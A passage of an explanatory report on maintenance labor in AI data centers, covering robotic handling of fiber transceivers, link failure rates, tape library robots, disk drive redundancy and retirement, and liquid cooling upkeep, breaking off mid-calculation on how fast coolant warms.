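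A recent experiment shows how hard even the basic movements are for a robot. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the chipmaker Analog Devices trained a robot arm to unplug a fiber connector, press it against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. They gave the robot about 100 remote-controlled demonstrations of each phase. With one camera on its wrist and another overlooking the board, the robot both grasped and reinserted the connector in 76 percent of 48 trials, compared with 36 percent with only the wrist camera. All the neighboring ports were empty because the two-finger gripper could not work cleanly among tightly packed connectors. The pad was a 3D-printed imitation, so the experiment didn't test whether the robot could get a fiber clean.

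The next step is to replace the transceiver. This takes much the same movement as reseating, but the technician has to bring a compatible model and clean the joint before closing it. A robot would need a stock of spares and a way to tell them apart.

If a new transceiver doesn't help, the technician replaces the cable. This usually means laying a new fiber in the trunks beside and above the racks, which takes far more reaching and climbing than work at a single port. The technician must also find both ends of the old cable among many that look the same, which is harder when connections are densely packed. Computer Weekly's *Amphenol makes fibre Pivot to support AI-scale data centre growth* (2026) describes a fiber panel with 192 connections in a single rack slot.

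Researchers are still developing robots that can do the separate parts of this job. *TRACE* (2026) presents a system that follows individual cables through clutter when all the cables are the same color. On 110 real arrangements, it did significantly better than earlier tracing methods and general-purpose AI models. A robot also has to put the cable in place, which is difficult because cables bend unpredictably and jam against whatever they touch. *CRAFT* (Chen, Chitambar and colleagues, 2026) presents a gripper with rollers that reduce friction, and reports 160 trials of routing cables around fixtures with two grippers. These trials used a test board, which is very different from an overhead trunk full of live fibers.

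The last resort is to replace the equipment at the end of the link: the server's network card, a line card (a removable board in a large switch), or the switch itself. Replacing a full switch may involve unplugging 96 modules and putting each back in the correct port. A robot would need both the dexterity to handle connectors and the strength to lift heavy equipment.

### Disturbing neighboring cables

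A repair can cause new faults, which Hong and colleagues call cascading failures. When technicians move fibers aside to reach a component, the links they touch can lose packets. Vibration can also disturb nearby hardware, sometimes permanently. These failures can confuse the diagnosis, because a link that was healthy before the repair may have a ticket afterward.

Operators do little preventive work on links, partly because cleaning every connector on a schedule would take many hours and might cause more failures than it prevented. Most technicians therefore open a rack only after something has failed.

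Robots might change this. Hong and colleagues propose that, before a repair, a robot could report which cables it is likely to touch so that software could move traffic off them. If reseating had already fixed several links on one switch, the robot could also reseat the rest when traffic is low. Neither idea has been tested by the group. Servicing healthy links would mean touching many more cables, so even with a gentle robot, an operator would need to compare the failures it prevented with those it caused.

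### How often links fail

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026), a survey of network failures, reports that 0.057 percent of Alibaba's links between servers and their first switch fail each month. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one such link each would have 57 failures a month, or about two a day.

A large cluster also has many links between switches. Borrill reproduces an industry projection from a November 2025 Open Compute Project session. The projection assumes three layers of switches and a smaller separate network, which works out to 7.5 transceivers per GPU. With two transceivers per link, 100,000 GPUs would need 375,000 links if every link is optical. The projection also assumes that a transceiver averages 10 million hours between complete failures and 300,000 hours between flaps.

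The table applies different rates to those 375,000 links. Alibaba's rate and the five-year figure cover only links between servers and switches, so applying them to the whole network gives a rough estimate.

| Rate | Share of links per month | Events per month | One event every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete transceiver failures, industry projection | 0.015% | 55 | 13 hours |
| Link failures at Alibaba | 0.057% | 214 | 3.4 hours |
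| Flaps, industry projection | 0.49% | 1,825 | 24 minutes |
| One failure per link every five years | 1.7% | 6,250 | 7 minutes |

In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, network switches and cables caused about 36 interruptions in 74 days. With one server link per GPU, this is 0.046 percent per link a month, close to Alibaba's rate, although Meta counted only faults that stopped the job.

The five-year figure looks much too pessimistic. Ferrero and colleagues use it as a hypothetical, to show that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first failure within half an hour. If the figure were accurate, Meta's job would have had about 1,300 link failures in 74 days, almost twice the 678 interruptions it actually had from all causes.

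The projection also gives one complete failure every seven days for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but its own assumptions imply one about every seven hours, so "days" is probably a slip. Borrill writes that a cluster with ten million transceivers would have a complete failure every few days, but if each transceiver fails on average once every 10 million hours, the cluster would have one every hour.

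At Alibaba's rate, the 375,000 links would need about seven repairs a day. If each repair takes two hours of a technician's time, including repeat visits, and each technician has six productive hours a day, the site needs 2.3 technicians at work each day. Flaps could easily raise that number. The projection implies 60 flaps a day, and Microsoft usually responds to a link's first ticket by reseating the transceiver, whether the link has failed or only flapped. If every flap led to a half-hour visit, the site would need another five technicians a day. The number of technicians therefore depends heavily on how much flapping the operator tolerates before the software creates a ticket.

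### Microsoft's two prototypes

Hong and colleagues chose network repairs for their first robots because links fail often and spare ones are expensive. Networks also already have traffic-control software that the robots could work with. The team built one machine to handle transceivers and another to clean them.

The first is an arm with a slim, light gripper. Cameras guide the arm to the right port, where the gripper gently parts the cables and takes hold of the transceiver's pull tab. The gripper puts pressure only on the parts of the transceiver designed for it, not on the fiber or its connector. The arm can then reseat or unplug the transceiver.

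The second machine is a cleaning unit. A technician or the first robot plugs in a transceiver with its fiber still attached. The unit then works through these steps:

1. Cameras and recognition software identify the type and size of the transceiver and cable.
2. A gripper detaches the fiber from the transceiver.
3. The unit inspects the end of each fiber and the inside of the transceiver.
4. It cleans whatever fails the inspection, using wet and dry methods for different kinds of dirt.
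5. It inspects the parts again and, if they pass, reconnects them quickly to keep out new dirt.

The unit inspects eight fiber cores in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person can. Its camera doesn't touch the glass, as technicians' usual tools do, so it is less likely to cause damage. When both machines work together, the whole job takes a few minutes, from unplugging the transceiver to putting it back. If the unit can't verify that a part is clean, it alerts a technician.

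Hong and colleagues do not say how often the unit calls for help, and they give no success rate for the gripper. The frequency of calls matters for staffing because a unit that called for help on one job in a hundred would save much more labor than one that called on every third job.

The paper's summary lists replacing fiber cables among the tasks the robots support, but the main text says the researchers were not working on replacement because it would involve laying new cable. The prototypes therefore cover the first two steps of the repair ladder. The researchers suggest that the arm could eventually handle the third step by carrying spare transceivers.

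The group has since tested the arm's main skill more thoroughly. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding and Planning* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with two cameras that builds a 3D model of the cables and pull tabs. A full scan takes a few minutes, but the robot can update a small area in seconds. Software then plans the shortest route to the target. The gripper may push cables down or sideways but not up, because a cable pushed up would stay above the gripper and might get caught when it closes.

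In 92.6 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes, the gripper reached the right position with only the target cable above it. On real equipment, the robot reseated the transceiver in 25 of 30 trials, or 83.3 percent. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 93 percent. Most failures were at the edges of the switch, where ties bundle the cables tightly.

The conditions were also easier than in many real racks. The cables were in a single row with some space between them, and the robot could handle only upright pull tabs. Sarantopoulos and colleagues report that the robot generally did not harm adjacent cables, but not whether those links lost packets. At seven link failures a day, a robot with an 83 percent success rate would leave about one failed reseating a day for people, in addition to failures in racks too crowded for it to enter.

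The group's Microsoft Research web page, *Future AI Infrastructure*, lists no robotics papers after that one. It describes plans for robots that work on hardware throughout its life, from assembling racks to removing them. It also lists fiber installation among the tasks the group's robots perform, although neither paper demonstrates a robot laying a cable.

### Small robots or humanoids

Hong and colleagues argue that the aisles, handles and tools made for people in data centers do not favor a robot with a human shape. In their view, people can work in data centers, but the facilities are not really designed around them. Even skilled technicians struggle with heavy parts high in a rack, and their fingers are often too thick to fit between cables. A humanoid robot would have most of the same difficulties. A gripper built for one task can be thinner and disturb fewer cables.

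They also expect small robots to be cheaper. Several machines can share parts, which simplifies their maintenance, and an operator can buy a few at a time. Some could stay inside a rack, while others could move along the front or back of a row.

The argument about grippers is convincing, and the experiment by He and colleagues supports it, since an ordinary two-finger gripper needed empty ports on every side. The argument about cost depends on how much work each robot gets. If 100,000 GPUs fill 1,400 racks, each with its own robot, and seven links fail a day, each robot would make a repair about once every 200 days. A robot shared by a row of 20 racks would make one about every ten days. Operators would probably need robots that move between rows or do several kinds of work, and both options bring back some of the complexity that Hong and colleagues want to avoid.

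A general-purpose robot could carry servers or operate switches when no cable needed attention. It could also use specialized grippers, so operators can choose the body and the hand partly independently. Operators are starting to gather their own evidence. Meta is testing robots on cable swaps and other tasks, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026).

Hardware that is easier to handle would help any kind of robot. Transceivers already have standard electrical contacts and latches, but the end that a person grips varies. Hong and colleagues recommend making that end more uniform so that a robot would not need to recognize and hold dozens of different designs.

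### Reducing cleaning and re-cabling

Better connectors could reduce cleaning. In an ordinary connector, the ends of two fibers touch, so a tiny speck between them can block the light. An expanded-beam connector widens the beam before it crosses the joint, so the same speck blocks much less of it. Converge Digest (2026) reported in July that Microsoft plans to install 3M's version in its Azure data centers. The companies say it needs less routine cleaning and inspection. They have not disclosed the number of sites or the schedule, according to BTW Media's *Microsoft to deploy 3M optical connectors in Azure data centres*. Existing links will still need cleaning unless someone replaces their connectors.

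Other equipment lets operators change connections remotely. A patch panel is a board where many fibers end, and a technician normally connects two of them by plugging in a short cable. In a robotic patch panel, a machine moves the plugs on command. Telescent, one of several manufacturers, sells such a system for large AI data centers, and Data Center Post reported that the company would demonstrate it in 2026 at OFC, an optical networking conference. The machine works in a space designed for it, with standard plugs in known positions, so it avoids most of the clutter that causes robots to fail at an ordinary rack.

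An optical circuit switch does a similar job faster, without moving plugs. It redirects light from one fiber into another, for example with tiny mirrors. Google uses these switches in clusters of its TPU chips to work around failures. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) proposes building the switching into the transceivers, so that the network can form new connections around a failed server. In the paper's evaluation, this design wasted less than a tenth as many GPUs after failures as Google's TPUv4 design or Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

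When a link runs from a server through a patch panel to a switch, this equipment can work around some faults on the switch side. If the switch's port or transceiver fails, the panel can connect the server to a spare port. If the fiber between the panel and the switch breaks, the panel can use another that a technician has already laid. But the panel cannot restore the link if the fault is in the server's network card, its transceiver or its only fiber to the panel. An optical circuit switch in the same place has the same limits.

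Neither device cleans a dirty fiber or removes a broken transceiver. People also have to lay all the fibers to the device, and each extra joint is another place where dirt can collect. But with enough spare ports and fibers, an operator could leave many faults until a technician had time to fix several in one visit.

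## Handling tapes and disk drives

Robots have moved magnetic tapes in data centers for decades, much longer than they have worked on servers or cables. They work inside a tape library, a closed cabinet or row of cabinets that holds tape cartridges in slots and the drives that read and write them. Each library has one or two robots, which carry cartridges between the slots and the drives. Tape suits data that an operator must keep but rarely reads, since a cartridge in its slot uses no electricity.

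IBM's current TS4500 tape library can have up to 18 cabinets and two robots. According to *IBM TS4500 R11 Tape Library Guide* (Gerrard, Coyne and colleagues, 2024), the largest version holds 23,170 cartridges in LTO format, the industry standard, or 17,550 of IBM's own type. Spectra Logic's *TFinity Plus Datasheet* lists a larger library, with up to 56,400 LTO cartridges and 168 drives.

### Following one request

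CERN (2026), the European particle physics laboratory, had over 1.4 exabytes (1.4 million terabytes) of physics data on tape in June, partly in TS4500s. When a physicist there asks for a file that exists only on tape, roughly the following happens:

1. Software looks up the file in a catalog of all the tapes, finds the right cartridge, and groups the request with others for the same cartridge.
2. The library's controller looks up which slot holds the cartridge with that barcode.
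3. If the drive still contains another cartridge, the robot takes it out and puts it in a slot.
4. The robot travels along a rail to the right column, moves up or down to the right row, and turns to face the slot.
5. One of its two grippers pulls out the cartridge.
6. The robot carries the cartridge to the drive and loads it.
7. The drive winds the tape to the file and copies it to solid-state drives.
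8. The drive rewinds and ejects the tape, and the robot takes it back to a slot.

The robot has already read the barcodes, so it doesn't have to search for the cartridge. Each time someone closes a library door, it scans the front cartridges again, which takes less than a minute per cabinet. It uses marks on the slots to find their exact positions. The slots on one wall hold up to five LTO cartridges, one behind another, so the robot sometimes has to move several to reach the one it needs. To reduce these extra moves, the library keeps frequently used cartridges in the door slots, which hold one each.

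Oracle's *Library Performance* says that in a library with about 3,000 slots, the robot brings a cartridge to a drive in 10 to 15 seconds, and an LTO drive then takes about 19 seconds to get ready. Winding the tape takes longer. Leduc (2025), in *CERN Tape Archive status and plans*, puts mounting and positioning at three minutes and rewinding and ejecting at another three. A drive therefore has to read each mounted tape for 24 minutes to spend 80 percent of its time reading. At 400 megabytes per second, it reads 576 gigabytes in that time, so CERN tries to keep files that physicists use together on as few tapes as possible.

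An older planning guide from IBM gives the maximum number of exchanges per hour, where one exchange covers steps 3 to 6 above.

| TS4500 size | One robot | Two robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cabinet | 490 | not available |
| 8 cabinets | 270 | 680 |
| 18 cabinets | 180 | 550 |

Even in the longest tape library, one robot can exchange cartridges every 20 seconds. This figure comes from IBM's models, which IBM says agree with its tests, and assumes that every cartridge is in an easily reached slot on a door. Actual speed also depends on the software. HPSS Collaboration's *Library Efficiency* reports that a TS4500 rose from 78 to 99 percent of its rated speed after changes to the storage software, one of which ensured that the robot never moved with empty grippers.

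HPE rates the robots in its MSL line, which includes a current library with up to 640 slots, for two million loads and unloads. Running around the clock, a robot would reach that total in 2.3 years at 100 an hour, or in 23 years at ten an hour. The rating measures wear and does not show how often cartridges jam.

### The work left for people

Someone has to load new cartridges into the tape library. On a TS4500, an operator fills a magazine of 16 or 18 cartridges and slides it into a port in the door, and the robot unloads it while continuing its other work. IBM's *Cartridge import and export performance* gives a maximum rate of over 600 cartridges an hour with one robot, if the operator spends less than 90 seconds on each magazine.

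At that speed, an operator could load enough cartridges to hold a year of CERN's new archive data in 8 to 23 hours, depending on the cartridge type. CERN archived 250 petabytes in the 12 months before Leduc's talk in December 2025, which would fill 5,000 of IBM's 50-terabyte cartridges or about 13,900 LTO-9 cartridges of 18 terabytes. Unpacking the cartridges would take extra time, as would labeling them unless the supplier ships them already labeled.

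People also replace tape drives. Bahyl's *Environmental efficiency of tape storage at CERN* (2024) counts 176 drives for physics data in seven libraries. IASA's *Costs*, part of a guide for sound archives, says that owners replace drives with newer technology every three to five years. At that rate, CERN would replace 35 to 59 a year. If each replacement takes an hour, loading cartridges and replacing drives would together take about two working weeks a year for more than an exabyte of data.

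That estimate leaves out repairs, which are harder to predict. A tape can lose its leader, the end piece that the drive pulls on, and a badly inserted magazine can block the robot. Gerrard and colleagues warn operators not to tilt a magazine, because a tilted one can go through the port and into the robot's path.

The robot also needs service. According to HPE's *Spectra T950 Tape Library QuickSpecs*, the T950 counts its robot's moves and can email the owner when a part is due for maintenance. It also cleans its own drives by loading a special cartridge. But it has only one robot, so the library must stop while a technician services the robot. The TS4500 can have a second robot that keeps working while a technician removes the first through a side door. A physical stop keeps the working robot out of the service area.

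Without a backup, a tape robot failure can make data unavailable for weeks. On January 18, 2021, the University of Oslo announced in *stornext tape library problems* that the manufacturer, Quantum, would replace the robotics in its tape library and that files stored only on tape were unavailable. The new robotics didn't fix the problem, and the library did not work again until February 19. Quantum has since introduced a library whose parts, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Scalar i7 RAPTOR Developed for Use with AI and Cloud Technologies*, customers can each replace in under five minutes, though this would have helped Oslo only if someone had known which part to replace.

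CERN guards against failures by having more equipment than it needs. *CTA Run3 Production Experience* describes an earlier setup of five tape libraries with about 40,000 cartridges, in which the laboratory could lose one library and still meet its commitments. Microsoft's Silica project, which stores data in glass, guards against robot failures within a single library. Several robots can reach each piece of glass, so all the data stays accessible if one robot fails. Microsoft also says the robots use a minimal number of inexpensive components to move. Silica is still a research project, so it has no operating record to compare with CERN's.

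### Moving data to new tapes

The largest recurring job is copying data from old cartridges to new ones, which CERN calls repacking. Newer cartridges hold more, and new drives often can't read old tapes. IBM's TS1170 drive, for example, works only with the 50-terabyte cartridge made for it.

Old tape can build up in large amounts, as it has at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory. Litvintsev (2026), in *FermiNews*, lists the contents of the laboratory's six tape libraries in May.

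| Cartridge type | Cartridges at Fermilab |
|---|---|
| LTO-7M | 7,492 |
| LTO-8 | 25,262 |
| LTO-9 | 14,475 |
| LTO-10 | 300 |

The LTO-7M cartridges hold 9 terabytes each, and only LTO-8 drives can read them. At an LTO-8 drive's rated speed of 360 megabytes per second, reading a full cartridge takes about seven hours. Reading all 7,492 would take 52,000 drive-hours, or 108 days with 20 drives running constantly. The robot can do every exchange in those 108 days, but people have to keep the old drives working, load the new cartridges and remove the old ones.

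CERN's experience suggests that drives and supplies limit this work more than labor does. According to minutes from CERN (2026), a repack that ended on March 13 had 34 drives assigned to it, and the staff then discussed how many to return to normal use. CERN's *CTA operations* (2026) reports that the laboratory had no 50-terabyte cartridges left, which made it harder to absorb peaks in incoming data.

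### Why a dead disk drive can wait

Unlike a tape, a hard disk or flash drive contains both the storage medium and the hardware that reads it. Nobody has to fetch a drive to read a file, so it stays in place in normal use. Technicians handle it only to install, replace or remove it.

Drives often cause repairs in storage-heavy systems. Disks caused more than half of the hardware faults in MaxCompute, Alibaba's system for processing large datasets, according to an article on BestHub, a site for software engineers. By comparison, solid-state drives caused only 4.4 percent of interruptions in the recurring 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues studied at Meta.

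Large storage systems survive these failures through redundant coding, also called erasure coding. In the simplest version, two drives hold data and a third holds a check value for each pair of bits, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. If the first drive holds 1011 and the second holds 0110, the third holds 1101. If the first drive fails, software can compare the other two in the same way to recover 1011.

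Larger systems use codes that let data survive several drive failures. A Reed–Solomon code treats *k* pieces of data as points on a polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1 and stores *m* extra points from the same curve. Any *k* points are enough to determine the curve, so the system can lose any *m* of the *k* + *m* pieces. With ten data pieces and four extra ones, each on its own drive, any four drives can fail without any data being lost. The encoded data takes up 1.4 times the space of the original, while three full copies take up three times the space and survive only two failures.

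Suppose that 1.5 percent of drives fail each year. The chance that a given drive fails in a given month is then about 0.00125. If nobody did anything for a month, the chance of losing at least five of a group's 14 drives, and with them some data, would be roughly

**2,002 × 0.00125⁵ ≈ 6 in a trillion**

where 2,002 is the number of ways to choose five drives out of 14. The real risk is higher because failures are not independent. A power fault or a bad batch can take out many drives at once, so operators spread each group over different racks.

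In practice, the software often replaces a lost piece within hours by reading ten surviving pieces, calculating the missing one and writing it to free space on another drive. After that, the only loss is the dead drive's capacity. At the same failure rate, a system with 10,000 drives would have about 150 failures a year. A technician who came once a month would find 12 or 13 dead drives, about 0.13 percent of the total. The operator could also leave all failed drives in place for five years, a policy called fail in place, and lose about 7 percent of the capacity.

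The coding doesn't help in the same way when the drive is inside a GPU server and holds only temporary data. Losing the data may not matter, but the server can be unusable until someone replaces the drive.

### Robots that handle drives

Disk drives are often hard for a robot to reach, since many storage servers hold them in deep drawers that a technician has to pull out from the rack. The drive itself seems well suited to robotic handling because it is light, comes in a few standard sizes, and usually slides straight into a connector without a cable.

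Yet companies have published little about robots that replace drives in working data centers. Another article on BestHub describes Tianxun, a wheeled robot that Alibaba has used to inspect its data centers. The article seems to date from around 2017 and lists replacing hard disks only as a future upgrade, so Alibaba may have gone further since.

RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* describes more recent work by Google, which showed video at a 2024 industry conference of large mobile robots "moving materials and managing media." The article calls this a test in one place and the start of deployment in another, and it doesn't specify whether the robots pulled drives out of running servers. It also says that Amazon has used robots to process used hardware, which extended the hardware's life by one to two years. Those robots handle equipment that has already been removed from the rack,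 so they have more room and can't interrupt running servers.

| Company | What the robots do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Inspect data halls | In use; drive replacement planned in the early account |
| Google | Move materials and handle storage media | Test or early deployment in 2024 |
| Amazon | Process used hardware | In use |
| Microsoft | Remove equipment at the end of its life | Research goal |

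Progress may be slow partly because redundant coding leaves little labor to save. If a technician takes 15 minutes to replace a drive, replacing the 150 that fail each year in the 10,000-drive system takes 37.5 hours, about one working week. A robot that did nothing else would be hard to justify, even at a site with ten times as many drives.

### Destroying retired drives

A drive still holds data after it leaves the server, so the operator has to erase or destroy it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines three levels of treatment. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands. Purging uses stronger methods, such as deleting the key of an encrypted drive, so that even a laboratory cannot recover the data. Destroying makes the drive unusable, for example by shredding it. A broken drive may not respond to an erase command, so operators generally shred it unless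 the data were encrypted.

The physical work is mostly keeping track of drives. Typically, a technician scans a drive's serial number when removing it and puts the drive in a locked container. Someone scans the number again at the shredder and compares the two lists. If a number is missing, staff have to find the drive. The final record usually includes the model and serial number, the method, date and place of destruction, and the names of the people who did and verified the work.

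A machine could do most of the scanning, carrying and shredding, and retiring old drives would give it steadier work than replacing failed ones. An operator that replaces 10,000 drives every five years retires an average of 2,000 a year, more than 13 times the number that fail. Retired drives also arrive in large batches. Somebody would still have to be responsible for the record and investigate missing drives. Encryption may save more labor than a robot, because software can delete the keys before anyone opens the rack. Many operators shred the drives anyway, which prevents the reuse that Amazon's robots are meant to increase.

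Tapes also have to be erased or destroyed. Once Fermilab has copied its old cartridges, staff will have to take thousands of them out of the tape libraries to do this.

### Comparing a tape library with a GPU rack

Four conditions make tape easy for robots, and a GPU rack meets them only in part.

| Condition | Tape library | GPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| One standard object | Same cartridge shape for many generations | Trays, plugs and hoses vary by maker and generation |
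| Fixed positions | Marked slots with nothing in front | Fixed slots, often behind loose cables |
| Enclosed space | Locked cabinet without people | Aisle shared with technicians |
| Slow pace | Seconds of handling, then minutes or hours of reading | Spare nodes let most repairs wait |

The standard has to be strict. IBM's own cartridges are slightly longer than LTO cartridges, so they need different slots, and a single TS4500 cabinet can't hold both. Server trays differ from one another much more, and a tray can weigh hundreds of times as much as a tape cartridge, which weighs about 200 grams.

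Positions are a problem for robots mainly because of cables. Tape cartridges and server trays both slide into fixed slots, but a cartridge connects to nothing until the robot pushes it into a drive. To handle a server tray, a robot has to get past the network cables and unplug some of them, which is as awkward as reaching a transceiver.

An enclosure keeps conditions inside a tape library constant. Spectra Logic's *How CERN Archives 1 EB of Experimental Data from the LHC* mentions air filters and positive pressure that keep out particles and insects. The enclosure also keeps people away from the robot, and opening a front door on a TS4500 cuts the robot's power. An operator could enclose an aisle of GPU racks in a similar way, but a technician making a repair by hand would then have to stop the robot for the whole aisle.

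GPU racks meet the condition about pace best. Accyotta's *Enterprise Tape* points out that a robot may spend seconds delivering a tape to a drive that then writes for hours. A server robot could work even more slowly, because a spare node usually takes over for a failed one within minutes.

But a server robot would also have far less to do. In the middle case for a site with 100,000 GPUs, technicians make about 14 server repairs a day. A single robot in the largest TS4500 can make that many tape exchanges in five minutes. Tape robots pay for themselves because a tape library can't work without constant handling, whereas a server tray moves only when someone installs, repairs or retires it.

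Tape robots also do simpler work than replacing GPU trays. They carry cartridges to and from drives but don't repair the drives, the rails or themselves. Technicians still do those repairs, and replacing a GPU tray is a similar sort of job.

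## Keeping the cooling system working

Spare nodes and redundant coding let many repairs wait for days. A cooling failure must usually be fixed much sooner, because the chips keep producing heat and one fault can affect a whole data hall. Software already runs most of the cooling equipment from minute to minute, while people do the maintenance and step in when the software can't handle a failure.

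### From the chip to the outdoor air

According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ordinary racks once drew at most 5 to 10 kilowatts. A modern AI rack can draw more than 100, and it needs liquid piped directly to its chips. The heat leaves the building by this route:

1. Coolant flows through a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels that sits on the chip, and absorbs the heat.
2. Hoses carry the warm coolant to a manifold, a pipe that serves every tray in the rack, and from there to a CDU.
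3. In the CDU, the heat passes through thin metal plates into the building's water. The two liquids never mix.
4. Pumps send the building's water to a dry cooler or a chiller. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow outdoor air over finned pipes. A chiller works like a refrigerator and can make the water colder than the outdoor air.
5. The chiller releases its own heat either through fans or through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest.

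| Stage | What software controls | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plates, hoses and manifold | Chip speed, leak alarms | Inspect hoses, replace seals and couplings |
| CDU | Pump speed, valves, coolant temperature, switch to a spare pump | Change filters, sample coolant, replace pumps and sensors |
| Building water loop | Pump speed, valves | Clean strainers, treat the water, repair leaks |
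| Chiller | Starts and stops, water temperature | Service compressors, handle refrigerant |
| Dry cooler | Fan speed | Clean the fins, replace fans |
| Cooling tower | Fan speed, water level | Remove sludge and scale, disinfect, drain for winter |

Cooling towers are open to the air, so they collect dust and leaves, and their warm water can breed *Legionella*, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Workers treat the water with chemicals and periodically empty the towers to scrub and disinfect them. Before a freeze, they drain towers and pipes that won't be in use, because ice can crack them.

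### What a CDU does by itself

Trane's *Installation, Operation, and Maintenance Coolant Distribution Unit* (2025) describes a one-megawatt unit that automates much of its routine control. The operator chooses a target, such as a fixed flow rate or pressure difference, and the unit adjusts its two pumps to maintain it. A valve keeps the coolant at the chosen temperature (36°C in the manual's example) by regulating how much building water reaches the heat exchanger. The unit also measures the room's humidity and keeps the coolant warm enough to prevent condensation on the pipes.

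The pumps can alternate, and if one fails the other keeps running. Up to four units can work as a group, with one in reserve that starts automatically if another stops. If communication between the units fails, each keeps running on the last settings it received.

The cooling system depends on accurate sensors. Of the 65 on/off alarms in the manual, 33 report a failed sensor or a reading that the unit can't calculate. A technician therefore has to check the temperature sensors against a calibrated one.

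### Routine maintenance

In *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*, McGlocklin (2026), who manages cooling engineering at Schneider Electric, attributes most of these failures to pumps, degraded coolant, leaks and sensors. Manufacturers' maintenance schedules cover all four. Vertiv (2026), in the manual for its CDU2300, gives much the same maintenance intervals as Trane. Motivair, another maker of cooling equipment, also gives much the same intervals for testing coolant.

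| Work | Interval | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Full CDU service | 3, 6 and 12 months after startup, then twice a year | Trane |
| Full CDU service | Every 6 months | Vertiv |
| Coolant test | At startup, then yearly, or twice a year for dense GPU systems | Motivair |
| Coolant sample to a laboratory | Every 6 months | Vertiv |
| Test of leak detection and pump changeover | Every 6 months | Trane |
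| Test of pumps and valves at their maximum settings | Yearly | Trane |
| Draining and refilling the coolant, if necessary | After 2 years | Trane |

The coolant is usually water with additives, often including propylene glycol. Inhibitors slow corrosion and biocides kill microbes, but both get used up. Vertiv warns that without them, corrosion, scale and microbial growth can make the system less reliable. Even a spare unit has to run regularly, because sediment settles in still water and prevents a protective layer from forming inside the pipes.

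Changing a filter, which Trane calls a strainer, shows what the work is like:

1. The technician finds the clogged strainer from the pressure readings, locks its pump on the control screen, and checks that the other pump is running.
2. The technician opens the rear door and closes the two valves that isolate the strainer.
3. A drain hose releases the pressure.
4. The technician loosens a clamp with a wrench and catches about four liters of coolant.
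5. The strainer comes out by its handle. The technician washes or replaces it, puts it back, and tightens the clamp to a set torque.
6. The refill pump restores the pressure, and the technician opens the valves slowly to let the air escape.
7. The technician unlocks the pump.

The racks can keep running throughout the procedure if the technician closes the right valves. Trane recommends practicing it several times before the racks go into operation. Other tasks carry similar risks. For example, switching Vertiv's unit from automatic control to manual mode shuts it down. In manual mode, which is mostly for finding faults, the unit does not respond to any alarms.

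A strainer might be easier for a robot to service than a transceiver, since the valves and clamp are in fixed places with no loose cables in front. But the robot would have to handle pressurized liquid, and it would have little to do between visits. Bigger jobs need heavier equipment, such as the lifting gear workers use to replace Vertiv's cabinet, which weighs 1,420 kilograms empty. Local rules also require technicians who handle the refrigerants in chillers to have a certificate.

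Routine maintenance of coolant distribution units (CDUs) takes few people. A site with 100,000 GPUs and 150 megawatts of heat would need 150 one-megawatt CDUs, or 200 if one in every four is kept in reserve. Servicing all 200 twice a year would take 400 visits. If each visit takes two technicians four hours, the total is 3,200 labor hours a year. At about 1,300 productive hours per employee, the site needs two or three people for this work. The first year requires 50% more visits. The estimate excludes breakdowns, and the chillers, cooling towers and building pumps need their own crews.

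Workers also have to fill, flush and sometimes empty closed loops, and dispose of the liquid. *Meta data center water discharges suspended* (James, 2026) reports that a contractor's purge of a closed loop at a Meta site in Cheyenne, Wyoming, spread rare metal-resistant bacteria into the city's reclaimed water system. The system was offline for months for cleaning, and the city revoked the contractor's right to discharge water.

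### Leaks

In a survey by the Uptime Institute (2023), 46 percent of 185 respondents named coolant leaks as a major barrier to liquid cooling, more than named any other barrier. Organizations already using liquid cooling were less likely to worry about leaks. They may have learned that leaks are rare, or the more worried organizations may have avoided liquid cooling.

Operators do not seem to have published measured leak rates for AI racks. *Liquid Cooling When Component Failure is Not an Option* (2024), a presentation by the coupling maker CPC, calls the reliability of the new cooling systems a gap in the industry's research. CPC estimates a basic failure rate for its couplings by aging them with heat, but such tests can't measure how often hurried technicians damage seals.

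Even a low leak rate could produce regular work at a large site. Suppose 100,000 GPUs fill 1,400 racks, and each rack has 27 liquid-cooled trays with two couplings each, for a total of 75,600 couplings. If one in 10,000 couplings leaks each year, technicians deal with about eight leaks. If one in 1,000 leaks, they deal with about 76, or three every two weeks. These rates are only examples, and the totals exclude leaks from hoses, valves and pipes.

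Sensors detect leaks in places such as the drip tray under the coolant distribution unit (CDU). Nvidia's *Leak Detection* says the company's GB200 racks have several built-in fail-safes and report leaks to the cluster's management software, which can list the affected nodes. A white paper from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, describes both manual and automatic responses. A technician can close a valve or separate a self-sealing coupling. Automatic systems can cut the power, close electric valves or shut down the CDU.

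Automatic shutdown limits the damage from a leak, but a false alarm can stop healthy servers, and shutting down a coolant distribution unit (CDU) cuts off coolant to every rack it serves. Leaving the decision to a technician avoids many needless shutdowns, but a real leak will run longer. Vertiv recommends automatic shut-off valves.

The CDU can also replace small coolant losses automatically. Vertiv's refills the loop from a reservoir of about 20 liters, which a leak of four liters a day would empty in five days. The unit raises an alarm well before then, when the level falls to the middle sensor, and eventually stops its fill pump from running if nobody refills the reservoir. A technician still has to find the leak, dry the equipment, replace the seal or hose, and let the air out of the loop.

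In a colocation building, the technician may also need to know who is responsible for a leak. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) suggests that the operator's responsibility could end at the coupling between the building's hose and the customer's rack.

### How fast the coolant warms

The time available after a failure follows from a standard formula:

**heat = mass × specific heat × temperature rise**

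Dividing the heat by the power of the rack gives the time. Take a 100-kilowatt rack whose loop holds 100 liters, including the rack's share of the pipes and CDU. Trane's manual uses a specific heat of 4,184 joules per kilogram per degree and a density of 997 kilograms per cubic meter, so the coolant weighs 99.7 kilograms. If all the heat goes into the coolant and none leaves it, each degree takes

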